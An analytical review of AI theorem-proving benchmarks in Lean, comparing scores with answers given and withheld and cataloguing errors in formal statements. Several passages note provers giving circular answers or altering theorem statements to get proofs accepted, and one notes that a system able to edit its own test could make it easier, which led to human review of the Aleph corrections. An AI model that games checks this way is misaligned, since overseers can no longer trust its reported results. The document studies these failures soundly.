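### A smaller loss with a separate model for the answers

The test in *Discover and Prove* uses a stronger prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 billion parameters, and gives it 32 attempts per problem. The prover works alone when the answer is given. When the answer is withheld, an open general-purpose model, GPT-OSS-120B, first works out an answer in English and writes it into the slot, so that the prover receives an ordinary answer-given statement. Liu and colleagues ran the system with and without a step in which GPT-OSS-120B checks and corrects its own solution before passing on the answer.

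| Problem set | Answer given | Withheld, with self-checking | Withheld, without self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (660) | 43 | 36 | 32 |
| miniF2F test set (244) | 215 | 201 | 204 |
| CombiBench (100) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| FIMO (149) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The scores on CombiBench and FIMO are again too low to be very useful. On the other two sets, the system lost 7 of 43 problems and 14 of 215, far fewer than half in each case.

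These totals include proof problems, which dilute any effect of withholding the answers. For the answer-withheld runs, Liu and colleagues report the answer problems separately. The system solved 19 of them on PutnamBench and 168 on miniF2F with self-checking, and 15 and 171 without it. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 17 proof problems on PutnamBench and 33 on miniF2F in both cases. Liu and colleagues don't break down the answer-given scores, but if Goedel-Prover solved the same number of proof problems there, it solved about $43-17=26$ answer problems on PutnamBench and $215-33=182$ on miniF2F. On this estimate, withholding the answers reduced the number of answer problems solved with self-checking by about 27% on PutnamBench and 8% on miniF2F.

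GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered every miniF2F problem that asks for an answer, so wrong answers can't explain the loss on that benchmark. The prover should have received the right theorem each time. Either the theorem was different after all, or the loss is due to chance.

The theorem could differ because the annotators had edited the statements, or because GPT-OSS-120B had the right answer in English but wrote it incorrectly in Lean. Models do make the second kind of mistake. In *Conjecturing*, GPT-4.1 received 457 problems with the correct answers already written in Lean, and had to write formal statements that used those answers. A language model acting as judge found the answer properly incorporated in 78.77% of first attempts, compared with 26.70% when GPT-4.1 wasn't given the answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 80.31% and 30.63%. Filling in the answer in a finished theorem is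 much easier than writing the whole theorem, so the error rate in *Discover and Prove* was probably far lower, though not necessarily zero.

On miniF2F, where both versions of the system had the same correct answers, their scores differed by three problems. The loss of 14 problems is larger, but two runs are a poor basis for estimating how much scores vary by chance.

### Two probabilities multiplied

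One can think of an answer-withheld score as the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{solved}) = P(\text{right answer}) \times P(\text{proof} \mid \text{right answer}).$$

An answer-given test measures the last term, the probability of proving the theorem when the right answer is supplied. If a system finds 80% of the answers and can prove 20% of the theorems when given the answers, the formula gives a score of 16%.

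The formula is exact for a single problem with one answer and one proof attempt. It can go wrong when we put in averages over a whole benchmark, because problems with easy answers often have easy proofs too. Imagine ten problems, of which five are easy and five are hard. On the easy ones, the system always finds the answer and proves it 40% of the time. On the hard ones, it finds the answer 60% of the time and never manages a proof. The average rates are 80% and 20%, as before, but the system solves

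$$\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.4 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 \times 0 = 20\%$$

of the problems on average. This is exactly its answer-given score. A fifth of its answers are wrong, and it loses nothing, because the wrong answers are all to problems it couldn't have proved anyway.

On PutnamBench, the self-checking system in *Discover and Prove* found 293 of 340 answers, or 86%. Multiplying the estimated 26 successes with answers given by 0.86 predicts about 22 successes, but the system solved 19. Without self-checking, it found 265 answers, which predicts about 20 successes, but it solved 15. If the provable problems were also the ones with easy answers, the prediction should have been closer to 26, and most of the loss would have come from something other than wrong answers, as on miniF2F. The counts are small and the 26 is an estimate, so this comparison is weak evidence. A list of which problems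 each run solved would settle whether the provable problems were also the ones with easy answers.

The number of attempts also changes the size of the loss. Suppose a prover has a 10% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt when the answer is right, and a 50% chance of guessing the answer. With one attempt, withholding the answer halves its chance of success, from 10% to 5%. With 32 attempts and the answer given, its chance is

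$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97.$$

If the prover makes a fresh guess in every attempt, its chance of success without the answer is $1-0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$. If it commits to one guess, its chance is $0.5 \times 0.97 \approx 0.48$. Withholding the answer therefore removes about a sixth of the prover's successes in the first case and half in the second. Fresh guesses might also explain why Kimina-Prover trailed at 1 and 8 attempts on CombiBench when the answers were withheld and then caught up at 16, although luck is an equally good explanation.

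### Leaving both blanks to the prover

Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of handling the answer. In the first, they gave Goedel-Prover-V2 the original file, with one blank for the answer and another for the proof. In the second, they asked a language model to find the answer and write the answer-given statement in a single step, without solving the problem in English first. They inspected the results of both by hand to remove circular answers.

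| Method | PutnamBench (660) | CombiBench (100) | miniF2F-Hard (244) | FIMO-Hard (149) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover fills both blanks | 23 | 9 | 57 | 3 |
| One step: find the answer while rewriting | 19 | 9 | 38 | 3 |
| Two steps: find the answer, then rewrite | 36 | 9 | 201 | 3 |

The relative differences are even larger without the proof problems, which need no rewriting. If each method solved the same 33 proof problems on miniF2F, the three methods solved about 24, 5 and 168 answer problems respectively. Subtracting the proof problems in the same way on PutnamBench leaves 6, 2 and 19. The 6 is close to the result of a later test by Sun and colleagues, in which the same prover, also with 32 attempts, directly solved 7 of 346 PutnamBench answer problems.

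Two comparisons on miniF2F, with the same prover and number of proof attempts, give very different estimates of how much a supplied answer helps. The score falls from 215 to 57 in one, a loss of 73%, and from 215 to 201 in the other, a loss of 7%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to training, since provers learn from statements with one blank and a file with two is unfamiliar. They add that models which can see the empty slot often give circular answers. Removing these answers by hand corrects the count, but it doesn't show what the prover could have done if it had used those attempts to look for a real answer.

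The first and last rows differ in more than unfamiliarity, because Goedel-Prover has to find the answers in one and GPT-OSS-120B finds them in the other. Goedel-Prover may just be bad at finding answers. But the one-step method, which has a language model find the answers instead of the prover, still scores lower than when the prover fills both blanks. GPT-OSS-120B finds most miniF2F answers easily when it can work in English, so the difficulty seems to come from having to find the answer and write Lean at the same time.

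Lin and colleagues provide independent evidence about unfamiliar formats. They gave provers statements with an empty slot and eight candidate answers, including the correct one. Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B, which had no training on this format, often altered the statement, which invalidates the proof, and succeeded on only 8.1% of the statements. After training on the format, it succeeded on 35.8% under matching rules. Some of that gain may come from better proving. However, Leanstral 1.5, a much larger prover, reached 34.0% without special training, under slightly different rules, and altered the statement less often than the small model.

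In October 2026, Lin and colleagues published the most recent controlled test of withholding an answer, as part of the same experiments. They kept the problems and the trained prover fixed and changed only whether the correct answer was among the eight candidates. The problems came from MATH, the AMC and the AIME, and the prover had five attempts at each statement.

| | Correct answer on the list | Correct answer missing |
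|---|---|---|
| Prover may propose its own number | 35.7% | 22.3% |
| Prover must choose from the list | 33.9% | 6.6% |

When the prover could propose answers, removing the right one from the list reduced its successes by about 38%. This comparison is better controlled than those above because the format stays the same and the prover was trained on it. But it measures something slightly different, since the prover has to pick the right answer from eight instead of receiving it, and the wrong candidates may mislead it or give it useful hints. The success rate also counts any answer that Lean accepts. Every available answer in the bottom right cell is wrong, so the 6.6% there must come from faulty formal statements, and some of the 22.3% presumably does too.

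### Budgets and edited statements

Paired tests should use the same amount of compute with and without the answer, which is easy to get wrong. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard from January 2026, on which Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 problems with 184 attempts per problem. In *Discover and Prove*, it solved 43 with 32 attempts. The two problem sets differ by 12 problems, which hardly matters here. Roughly six times the attempts doubled the score, whereas withholding the answers lowered it by seven problems. A modest difference in compute could therefore hide the whole effect of withholding the answers or be mistaken for it.

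*Discover and Prove* allows 32 proof attempts in both settings, but when the answer is withheld, the system also uses a second, larger model that may check its work up to 30 times. This extra compute doesn't matter if the aim is to isolate the prover, since it goes into finding the answer and the prover sees only the result, but it should count when comparing the cost of solving a problem in each setting. The added cost may be small. When Sun and colleagues ran their own two-model system on PutnamBench, finding the answers cost $24.50 and the proofs cost about $450.

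Edited statements are a more serious concern. While adding the answer slots for MiniF2F-Hard, the annotators repaired about 15 errors in the old statements. Eight of these repairs added a requirement to prove that a maximum or minimum can be reached. The system solved 14 fewer miniF2F problems without the answers. Repairs on this scale could account for much of that loss, but the similar numbers do not prove it, since the prover may have failed on some of the repaired problems before the repairs or solved them afterwards.

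Adding a slot can itself make a theorem harder. Liu and colleagues illustrate their work with Problem 2 of the 1962 IMO, which asks for all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. In the old answer-given version, the prover assumes that $x$ satisfies the inequality and proves that $x$ lies in a certain interval. In the new version, it has to prove that the set of solutions equals the answer, so it also has to show that every number in the interval works. (The two versions don't even use the same inequality. The old one has

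$$\sqrt{3-x}-\sqrt{x+1} > \tfrac12,$$

and the new one takes the square root of the left side first, which changes the upper end of the interval from $1-\sqrt{31}/8$ to $1-\sqrt{127}/32$.) If a prover succeeds on the old version and fails on the new one, the missing answer may have nothing to do with it.

PutnamBench and CombiBench don't have this problem to the same degree, because the same file serves for both settings and only the slot changes.

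### What an answer-given score still measures

Answer-given scores are still valid estimates of the second factor in the formula, the chance of a proof when the answer is right. On PutnamBench, this factor limited the system in *Discover and Prove*. The system had 293 correct answers but proved only 19 of them, so even perfect answers would have left most of the problems unsolved.

Comparing two provers on the same answer-given statements is a fair test of proof writing, but the ranking may change when the provers must also find the answers. On MiniF2F-Solving, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 beat InternLM2.5-StepProver by 201 to 190 with the answers and lost by 84 to 103 without them. We can't tell whether InternLM2.5-StepProver was better at finding answers or just better at handling statements with a gap where the answer belongs. Either way, someone who needed a prover that could find answers as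 well as prove them would have picked the wrong one based on the answer-given scores.

### A cleaner experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest models of 2026 on the same competition problems with and without the answers. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on PutnamBench only with the answers withheld. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-5 together with Aristotle, a much stronger proving system than Goedel-Prover-V2, on five problems from each of their four sets. The combination solved 13 of the 20, but they also didn't run it with the answers given.

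A better test would use three versions of each problem. In the first, the slot contains the answer. In the second, the slot is empty, but the instructions give the answer, so the model only has to write it in Lean. In the third, the slot is empty and the model isn't told the answer. The difference between the first two scores would show how much the format lowers the score, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of having to find the answer. Existing tests of provers have only the first and third versions, or something close to them, which is why their results are hard to interpret.

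The theorem below the slot, the Lean version and the total compute should stay the same across settings, and researchers should report results at several compute budgets. They should apply the same answer check to every submission, and count wrong answers, circular answers and correct answers without a proof separately. Proof problems, which are identical in every setting, would be a useful control because running them once per setting would show how much scores vary by chance.

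The researchers should also publish results for each problem. Suppose a model solves 26 problems with the answer and 19 without it. It could have solved seven problems only with the answer and none only without it. If the answer made no difference, and each problem solved in only one setting were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. The same totals could also come from twelve problems solved only with the answer and five solved only without it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time. None of the three groups reports its paired results in a way that distinguishes such cases.

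Choosing the problems is harder. By January 2026 the leading system on the PutnamBench leaderboard had solved 668 of 672 problems with the answers given. For such a system, the second factor in the formula is nearly 1, so its answer-withheld score would measure almost only its ability to find answers. This is a big improvement on the floor effect in CombiBench. But a model that remembers the published Putnam answers would lose very little when they are withheld, so the problems should come from contests held after the models' training data ends, and enough of them should have answers that are hard to guess.

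## How often systems find the right answer before proving it

Some systems divide an answer problem between two models, one that finds the answer and one that proves it. Researchers can then count right answers and finished proofs separately. Liu and colleagues reported both counts in *Discover and Prove*, and Sun and colleagues did so for a system called Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove. Both systems found more than 80% of the answers to PutnamBench's answer problems but finished a proof for only about one problem in twenty.

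### Solving the problem in English first

In Discover and Prove, the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-120B does everything up to the formal proof:

1. It writes a full solution in English. Its instructions tell it to report partial results if it can't finish, and not to guess.
2. It rereads the solution as a grader and lists the flaws. A "critical error" breaks the argument. A "justification gap" is a step that may be true but needs a better reason.
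3. It revises the solution, or argues back where it disagrees with the list, and grades the result again. After 30 failed attempts, the system falls back on an unchecked solution.
4. It copies the final answer into the answer slot and leaves the rest of the Lean file alone.

Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove the completed statement. It receives the answer but not the English solution, so it has to find a proof from scratch even if GPT-OSS-120B has already written a good one. Liu and colleagues left the solution out because English steps often don't fit well into a Lean proof, though they count the weak connection between the two models as a limitation.

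| Problem set | Answer problems | Right answers without self-checking | Right answers with self-checking | Proved, with self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 340 | 265 (78%) | 293 (86%) | 19 |
| CombiBench | 45 | 29 (64%) | 32 (71%) | 1 |
| FIMO-Hard | 70 | 38 (54%) | 43 (61%) | 0 |
| MiniF2F-Hard | 197 | 197 (100%) | 197 (100%) | 168 |

The gap between answers and proofs is starkest on FIMO-Hard, with 43 right answers and no proofs. On MiniF2F-Hard, which consists mostly of easier school problems, the prover finished 85%.

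Self-checking helped a little everywhere except on MiniF2F-Hard, where there was nothing left to gain. Most of the benefit came early: with a limit of ten rounds instead of 30, the system already found 292 of the PutnamBench answers. It was best at catching slips. When Liu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause, minor arithmetic errors on FIMO-Hard fell from nine to four. Misread problems on CombiBench stayed at three. In one of these, an IMO problem from 2010, the model invented a move that the rules don't include, and rereading its own solution didn't bring the mistake to light. (The categories cover only 18 of the 32 wrong FIMO-Hard answers without self-checking, so this is a partial picture.)

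### Searching small cases by computer

In Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove, GPT-5.4 first writes Python programs that search small cases or compute the answer directly, and reads their output, for up to ten rounds. It then proposes a general answer in Lean. If the answer doesn't compile or fails the vocabulary check described earlier, GPT-5.4 can try again, up to five rounds.

Putnam 1990 A1 is a good example. The sequence in this problem begins with $T_0=2$, followed by 3 and 6. After that, each term depends on the three before it:

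$$T_{k+3} = (k+7)\,T_{k+2} - 4(k+3)\,T_{k+1} + 4(k+1)\,T_k \qquad (k \ge 0).$$

The task is to write $T_n$ as the sum of two well-known sequences. GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that printed 2, 3, 6, 14, 40, 152, 784 and so on, and recognized $n! + 2^n$, since $14 = 6+8$, $40 = 24+16$ and $152 = 120+32$. It then checked that $n!$ and $2^n$ each satisfy the recurrence. With $2^k$ in place of $T_k$, dividing the right side by $2^k$ leaves

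$$4(k+7) - 8(k+3) + 4(k+1) = 8 = 2^3,$$

as it should. Since the first three terms also match, the formula holds for every $n$ by induction. Confirming the guess is thus almost the whole proof, and this is one of the few Putnam problems that the system solved completely.

In the proof stage, the system first tries Lean's standard tactics and then Goedel-Prover-V2. It also tries to prove that the proposed answer is wrong. If it succeeds, GPT-5.4 receives that result and looks for another answer. Removing this refutation step made little difference. The system found one fewer answer on the MathArena problems and no fewer on PutnamBench. The step probably helped so little because there were few wrong answers to catch and refuting one in Lean can be as hard as any other proof.

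The next table shows the results by contest. Apex is a set of 12 problems that MathArena's team chose because leading models kept failing them. Both systems had 32 proof attempts per problem, except on PutnamBench, where GPT-5.4 had four.

| Problems | Number | Right answers, GPT-5.4 alone | Right answers, full system | Proved, GPT-5.4 alone | Proved, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 28 | 29 | 8 | 11 |
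| Harvard–MIT, February 2026 | 33 | 26 | 32 | 5 | 7 |
| Apex | 12 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All MathArena problems | 75 | 58 | 68 | 13 | 18 |
| PutnamBench | 346 | 290 | 303 | 8 | 17 |

The extra answers come from the programs. When Sun and colleagues switched off only the search stage, the totals fell back to 58 and 290, the same as GPT-5.4 alone. The model also ran more programs on harder problems, about 2.5 per AIME problem and 8.2 per Apex problem. The smaller open model Qwen3-32B also improved, from 35 answers to 39 on the MathArena problems and from 201 to 217 on PutnamBench.

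Finding the answers costs much less than proving them. For the 75 MathArena problems, Sun and colleagues paid $8.60 to find answers with GPT-5.4 and estimated that the proof attempts cost $102, assuming $2 per GPU hour. Each right answer cost about 13 cents, and each finished solution about $6. On PutnamBench the figures are about 8 cents and $28. Using GPT-5.4 alone on the MathArena problems cost $341, or about $26 per finished solution, so it makes sense to leave the proofs to a cheaper specialist model.

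The size of that specialist mattered much only on PutnamBench. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 instead of the 32-billion one, the system solved 7 PutnamBench problems rather than 17, and 17 MathArena problems rather than 18. Both versions started from the same answers.

### Trying many answers

A system can try many candidate answers to a problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO in Lean, used general language models to propose hundreds of candidates, so only one of them had to be right. The drawback is that each candidate needs its own proof search. AlphaProof's combined score with AlphaGeometry, a separate geometry system that solved a fourth problem, was worth a silver medal, though newer systems have since done better.

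In October 2026, Lin and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the repeated work, which they called joint proof. A solver writes eight solutions in ordinary language, and a program collects the distinct answers. Another model writes a single Lean statement with a placeholder for the answer. The prover receives this statement and all the candidate answers. It lists the values for which it predicts its proof will work, then writes that one proof. Lean puts the listed values into the statement one at a time and checks the same proof against each.

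Lin and colleagues trained two small provers for this, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on about 5,000 examples of the new format, then used reinforcement learning, in which the prover earned a reward whenever Lean accepted a listed value. (The reward was higher if two different values passed, because that can expose a faulty statement.)

The test used 630 problems from MATH, the AMC and the AIME, with eight prover calls per problem. The baseline was the untrained version of each prover, which had to divide its eight calls among the candidates. With the weakest solver, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter prover proved the correct answer for 40.5% of the problems, against 34.6% for its baseline. With the strongest solver and the larger prover, the gain was smaller, from 45.2% to 46.5%.

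More impressively, joint proof reached the baseline's final accuracy with a budget of 16,400 prover tokens per problem, compared with 104,700 for the baseline, and Lean spent 45% as much time checking proofs as it did for the baseline. Some of the reduction must come from the extra training, because the two methods used different versions of the provers.

Lin and colleagues also found that the most common answer from the strongest solver, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 94.1% of the time, about twice as often as any prover could prove the answer. On the 2026 AIME, no combination of solver and prover proved more than two of the 30 answers.

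The methods can also be combined by taking an answer that Lean has accepted, if there is one, and the most common answer otherwise. With the weakest solver, this raised accuracy from 52.9% to 59.8%. With Qwen3.5-9B, the best result was 94.7%, barely above the vote alone, because the provers succeeded mostly on problems that the solver already answered consistently. This is direct evidence that, as suggested earlier, problems with easy answers tend to have easy proofs.

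### Does the gap show a weakness in formal reasoning?

Liu and colleagues contrast language models that find over 80% of the answers on PutnamBench with provers that complete under 10% of the proofs. They conclude that formal reasoning is the bottleneck. The numbers are right, and the prover solved only 43 of 660 problems even when the statements included the answers, so missing answers weren't what held it back. But a gap like this could have several causes besides weak formal reasoning.

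The two percentages come from different models, GPT-OSS-120B for the answers and Goedel-Prover-V2 for the proofs. But the gap also appears within a single model. Working alone on the MathArena problems, GPT-5.4 found 58 of 75 answers but finished only 13 solutions in Lean. The 13 may be too low, because on another 19 problems its only compiled files had inadmissible answers, most of them probably circular. Even if it had solved all 19 properly, the total would be 32.

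The choice of prover matters a great deal, however. In the small test mentioned earlier, GPT-5 with Aristotle solved three of the five PutnamBench problems. Five problems are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a system with a true rate below 10% would solve three or more of them less than 1% of the time. The best system on the PutnamBench leaderboard has also proved nearly every problem when given the answer. The figure of under 10% therefore describes one open prover with 32 attempts and is little evidence of what formal methods can do.

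#### Memory

Some of the right answers on PutnamBench may come from memory, since the solutions are public. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because the developers of GPT-OSS-120B and Goedel-Prover-V2 haven't published the training data. The worry is reasonable, since *MathArena* (2025) reported strong signs that models had already seen the 2024 AIME.

Problems from new contests provide a control because the model can't have seen them in training. Of Sun and colleagues' 75 MathArena problems, 63 come from the 2026 AIME and Harvard–MIT contests, after GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025. Sun and colleagues also date the other 12, the Apex problems, to 2026, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a later account of MathArena, dates them to between January and August 2025. On the 63 newer problems, the full system found 61 of the answers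 (97%) and proved 18 (29%).

So the gap can appear even when a model doesn't remember the answers. The control can't show how many of the 303 Putnam answers came from memory, because the new problems are from different and generally easier contests. One faint hint of memorization is that running programs helped GPT-5.4 less on PutnamBench. On the 63 new problems it fixed most of the model's mistakes, raising the total from 54 to 61, but on PutnamBench it raised the total by only 13 when 56 answers were missing. This could be because GPT-5.4 already remembered many of the Putnam answers that a search could find, or because Putnam answers, which are often functions or infinite sets, are harder to find by searching small cases.

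#### Guessing

Some answers are easy to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time. If a benchmark had only such questions, a system that knew 72% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest would score

$$0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.5 = 86\%,$$

the same as Discover and Prove on PutnamBench. Most answer slots hold numbers, sets or functions, so blind guessing can't account for much of that score. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

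Educated guessing is a bigger concern. Someone who computes eight terms of the 1990 sequence and spots $n!+2^n$ has the right answer before proving anything, and contest answers are usually neat enough for this to work. Models do submit answers they can't justify. On MathArena's August 2026 set of research questions, GPT-6 Astra got 13 final answers wrong, and Dekoninck and colleagues report that it had presented all 13 as guesses. Neither Discover and Prove nor Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove reports how many right answers had a sound argument behind them.

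### Graded proofs in natural language

A bare answer also takes much less work than a proof in any language. Finding out how much of the gap comes from Lean requires knowing how often models can prove their answers in English.

In 2025, models often couldn't prove the answers they found. Dekoninck and colleagues recall that the best model released before that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) scored just under 5% on it, when models were already doing well on the AIME. At the IMO that summer, the top publicly available models earned slightly less than 40% of the marks. By 2026, the strongest models had almost closed the gap between finding answers and proving them. The table below compares MathArena's scores on final-answer problems with its scores for written proofs at the 2026 USAMO, which a panel of models graded and people then reviewed.

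| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The columns cover different problems, and the final-answer set includes the Apex problems, so GPT-5.5's higher proof score doesn't show that it is better at proofs than at answers. Models with similar final-answer scores had very different proof scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found slightly more final answers than GPT-5.4 but scored 21 percentage points lower on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to GPT-5.4 on answers but earned half as many marks for its proofs.

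Results from official graders are similar. The Putnam organizers marked model-written solutions to the 2025 contest, and a system built on DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron model earned 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO without a proof assistant, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the same exam, both in each provider's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, which makes a model work in rounds and searches for counterexamples to the claims in its proofs. Every model with room to improve scored higher in AutoFyn, so a score for written proofs also depends on the software around the model.

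GPT-5.4 is a useful case because it has been scored on answers, English proofs and Lean proofs. It earned 95% of the marks for English proofs at a hard olympiad, but finished Lean solutions to only 13 of 75 problems drawn mostly from easier contests. Most of the gap between its answers and its Lean proofs seems to come from the move from English to Lean, rather than from difficulty proving the answers. This supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion, at least for models of that generation.

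The comparison is rough, though. MathArena ran GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting, while Sun and colleagues spent $341 on up to 2,400 attempts. If GPT-5.4 made all 2,400, the average attempt cost about 14 cents, which buys fewer than 10,000 output tokens. A larger budget might have produced many more Lean proofs.

On research mathematics, newer models are still worse at proving theorems in Lean than at finding final answers. In MathArena's September 2026 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer to 91.5% of questions and proved 35.8% of a separate set of theorems in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 got fewer answers right (82.1%) but proved more theorems (47.2%). The theorems were new results whose proofs a reviewer thought people could reasonably formalize, so they are a much harder test than old Putnam problems.

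English proofs have their own weakness, which is that somebody has to grade them. Model graders gave the Nemotron system about 32 points at the IMO, two more than the official graders did, because they gave too much credit on the two problems it hadn't solved. During development, the system also accepted a proof that claimed the wrong optimum. Three versions of Nemotron graded the proof eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times, although a simple counterexample shows that the answer is wrong. Lean would have rejected that proof, provided that the formal statement matched the original problem.

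## Errors in formal statements and their link to the answer format

Formal statements often don't match the problems they come from, and Lean can't detect this. A mismatch can make a theorem easier than the original problem, harder, or impossible to prove, so errors can raise or lower a benchmark score. Some errors are unrelated to answers, while others arise because the formalizer wrote the answer into the theorem without requiring a full proof that it is correct.

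### Right answers with too little to prove

The old answer-given version of Problem 2 from the 1962 IMO, the inequality problem mentioned earlier, is a good example. Lightly tidied, the theorem that Liu and colleagues print in *Discover and Prove* reads:

```lean
theorem imo_1962_p2 (x : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 0 ≤ 3 - x)
    (h₁ : 0 ≤ x + 1)
    (h₂ : 1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)) :
    -1 ≤ x ∧ x < 1 - Real.sqrt 31 / 8 := by
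  sorry
```

The theorem states that every solution lies between $-1$ and $1-\sqrt{31}/8 \approx 0.304$, but not that every number in between is a solution. A wider, wrong interval would therefore also be provable, since the same assumptions imply $x<1$ and $x<100$. Only an interval that leaves out a solution would make the theorem false. The lower bound is trivial because $-1 \le x$ is the assumption `h₁` rearranged.

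To check the upper endpoint, write $x = 1-t$ and let $c$ be the number on the other side of the inequality. At the boundary, $\sqrt{2+t}-\sqrt{2-t}=c$, and squaring gives

$$4 - 2\sqrt{4-t^2} = c^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t^2 = 4 - \frac{(4-c^2)^2}{4}.$$

With $c=\tfrac12$ this gives $t=\sqrt{31}/8$, as in the theorem. The English problem has the extra square root mentioned earlier:

$$\sqrt{\sqrt{3-x}-\sqrt{x+1}} > \tfrac12.$$

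Squaring both sides changes $c$ to $\tfrac14$, so $t=\sqrt{127}/32$ and the upper endpoint is about 0.648. Each endpoint is therefore correct for its own inequality. Liu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the missing direction of the proof, and they don't mention the missing square root in their caption.

The one-way form can hide this kind of slip. Suppose a formalizer drops the outer square root but copies the English answer, $1-\sqrt{127}/32$. The theorem then becomes the statement that every solution of the simpler inequality lies below about 0.648. That is true, since they all lie below about 0.304, so a prover could succeed without anyone noticing the error. In the answer-withheld version, the set of solutions has to equal the set in the answer slot, so the same slip would make the intended answer unprovable.

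Maximum and minimum problems have a similar weakness. The minimum of $x^2-2x+1$ is 0, because the expression equals $(x-1)^2$ and is 0 at $x=1$. A formalizer might write

$$\forall x,\; x^2-2x+1 \ge 0.$$

This shows only that the expression never goes below 0. The statement would still be true with $-5$ in place of 0, although $-5$ is not the minimum. The missing claim is that some $x$ gives the value 0. Mathlib's `IsLeast`, which the AIME triangle problem uses, requires both the bound and a case that reaches it. Here, proving the missing claim takes one substitution, but in some olympiad problems finding a case that reaches the bound is the hard part.

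This was by far the most common error that Liu and colleagues repaired. It accounted for the eight cases in miniF2F mentioned earlier and eight of the roughly 20 repairs in FIMO. They also found two incomplete goals in each benchmark and three statements with extra assumptions, such as the $c=2$ that gave away part of an answer.

Another miniF2F problem asks for the $x$ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{x+\sqrt{x+\sqrt{x+\cdots}}} = 9.$$

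The answer to one problem is 72, but the old Lean theorem concluded only that $9=\sqrt{x+9}$, an intermediate step, and did not contain 72. Ospanov and colleagues changed the conclusion to $x=72$. They also found the opposite error in the Lean version of an AMC question, which required an additional solution when the question called only for a possible one.

### Errors unrelated to the answer

When Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench in July 2024, it took David Renshaw less than half an hour to spot a mistake in Putnam 2008 B5, the example in their own paper. Adam Topaz then found the same mistake in Putnam 1988 A2. The formalizers had used default arguments as if they were definitions. A smaller example shows the difference:

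```lean
theorem with_default (n : ℕ := 4) : n = 4 := by
  sorry

theorem with_assumption (n : ℕ) (hn : n = 4) : n = 4 := by
  exact hn
```

Lean uses the default value 4 only when somebody later applies the first theorem without choosing an $n$, so the theorem means that every natural number equals 4. In B5, the default argument was supposed to define the condition on the function $f$. As written, the theorem covered any condition, including one that every function meets. It was therefore false, and no prover could have proved it, with or without the answer. The version of B5 shown earlier avoids the problem by stating the definition as an assumption, `hfqsat`.

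Eric Wieser reported a second mistake in August, which affected a handful of the files. By default, Lean treats certain undeclared names as new variables and applies the theorem to all their possible values. A formalizer who writes π without loading its notation can therefore end up with a theorem about all numbers instead of the constant π. Wieser had also found a problem in which every triangle had area zero because the team had defined area as a volume. That definition works in the plane, but a triangle in three-dimensional space has zero volume.

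Library definitions can also differ from school mathematics. One miniF2F problem assumes that $r^{1/3}+1/r^{1/3}=3$ and asks for a proof that $r^3+1/r^3=5778$. At school, the cube root of $-8$ is $-2$. Mathlib's power function for real numbers instead gives $(-8)^{1/3}=1$, because for negative $r$ it returns $|r|^{1/3}\cos(\pi/3)$, or half the cube root of $|r|$. If $s=|r|^{1/3}$, the assumption becomes

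$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac{2}{s}=3,$$

which holds for $s=3+\sqrt5$. The corresponding $r$ is negative, so $r^3+1/r^3$ is negative too and can't be 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the original statement fails for a negative $r$. It was one of 16 unprovable statements that they found in miniF2F.

Errors also remained in PutnamBench after the first round of repairs. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) describes an August 2026 run in which the company's system, Aleph, proved all 672 Lean statements after correcting 28 of them (about 4%). Aleph had the original English problems as well as the Lean versions, and proposed a correction when the two did not match. People at the company checked every proposal, and the official dataset now includes all 28 corrections. This review was necessary because a system that can edit its own test could make it easier. If all 28 errors were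 still present in January 2026, when the leading system had solved 668 of the 672 problems, then at least 24 of the faulty statements already had accepted proofs. Logical Intelligence doesn't report how many of the errors concerned answers.

Careful human review doesn't remove every error either. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 research theorems that people formalized and reviewed by hand. Later audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. In seven more cases, the formalization matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption the theorem needed to be true. Formal Conjectures had merged 511 such corrections by October 2026, when it held 3,604 statements. Research theorems are usually harder to state than contest problems, so these rates probably don't carry over to PutnamBench.

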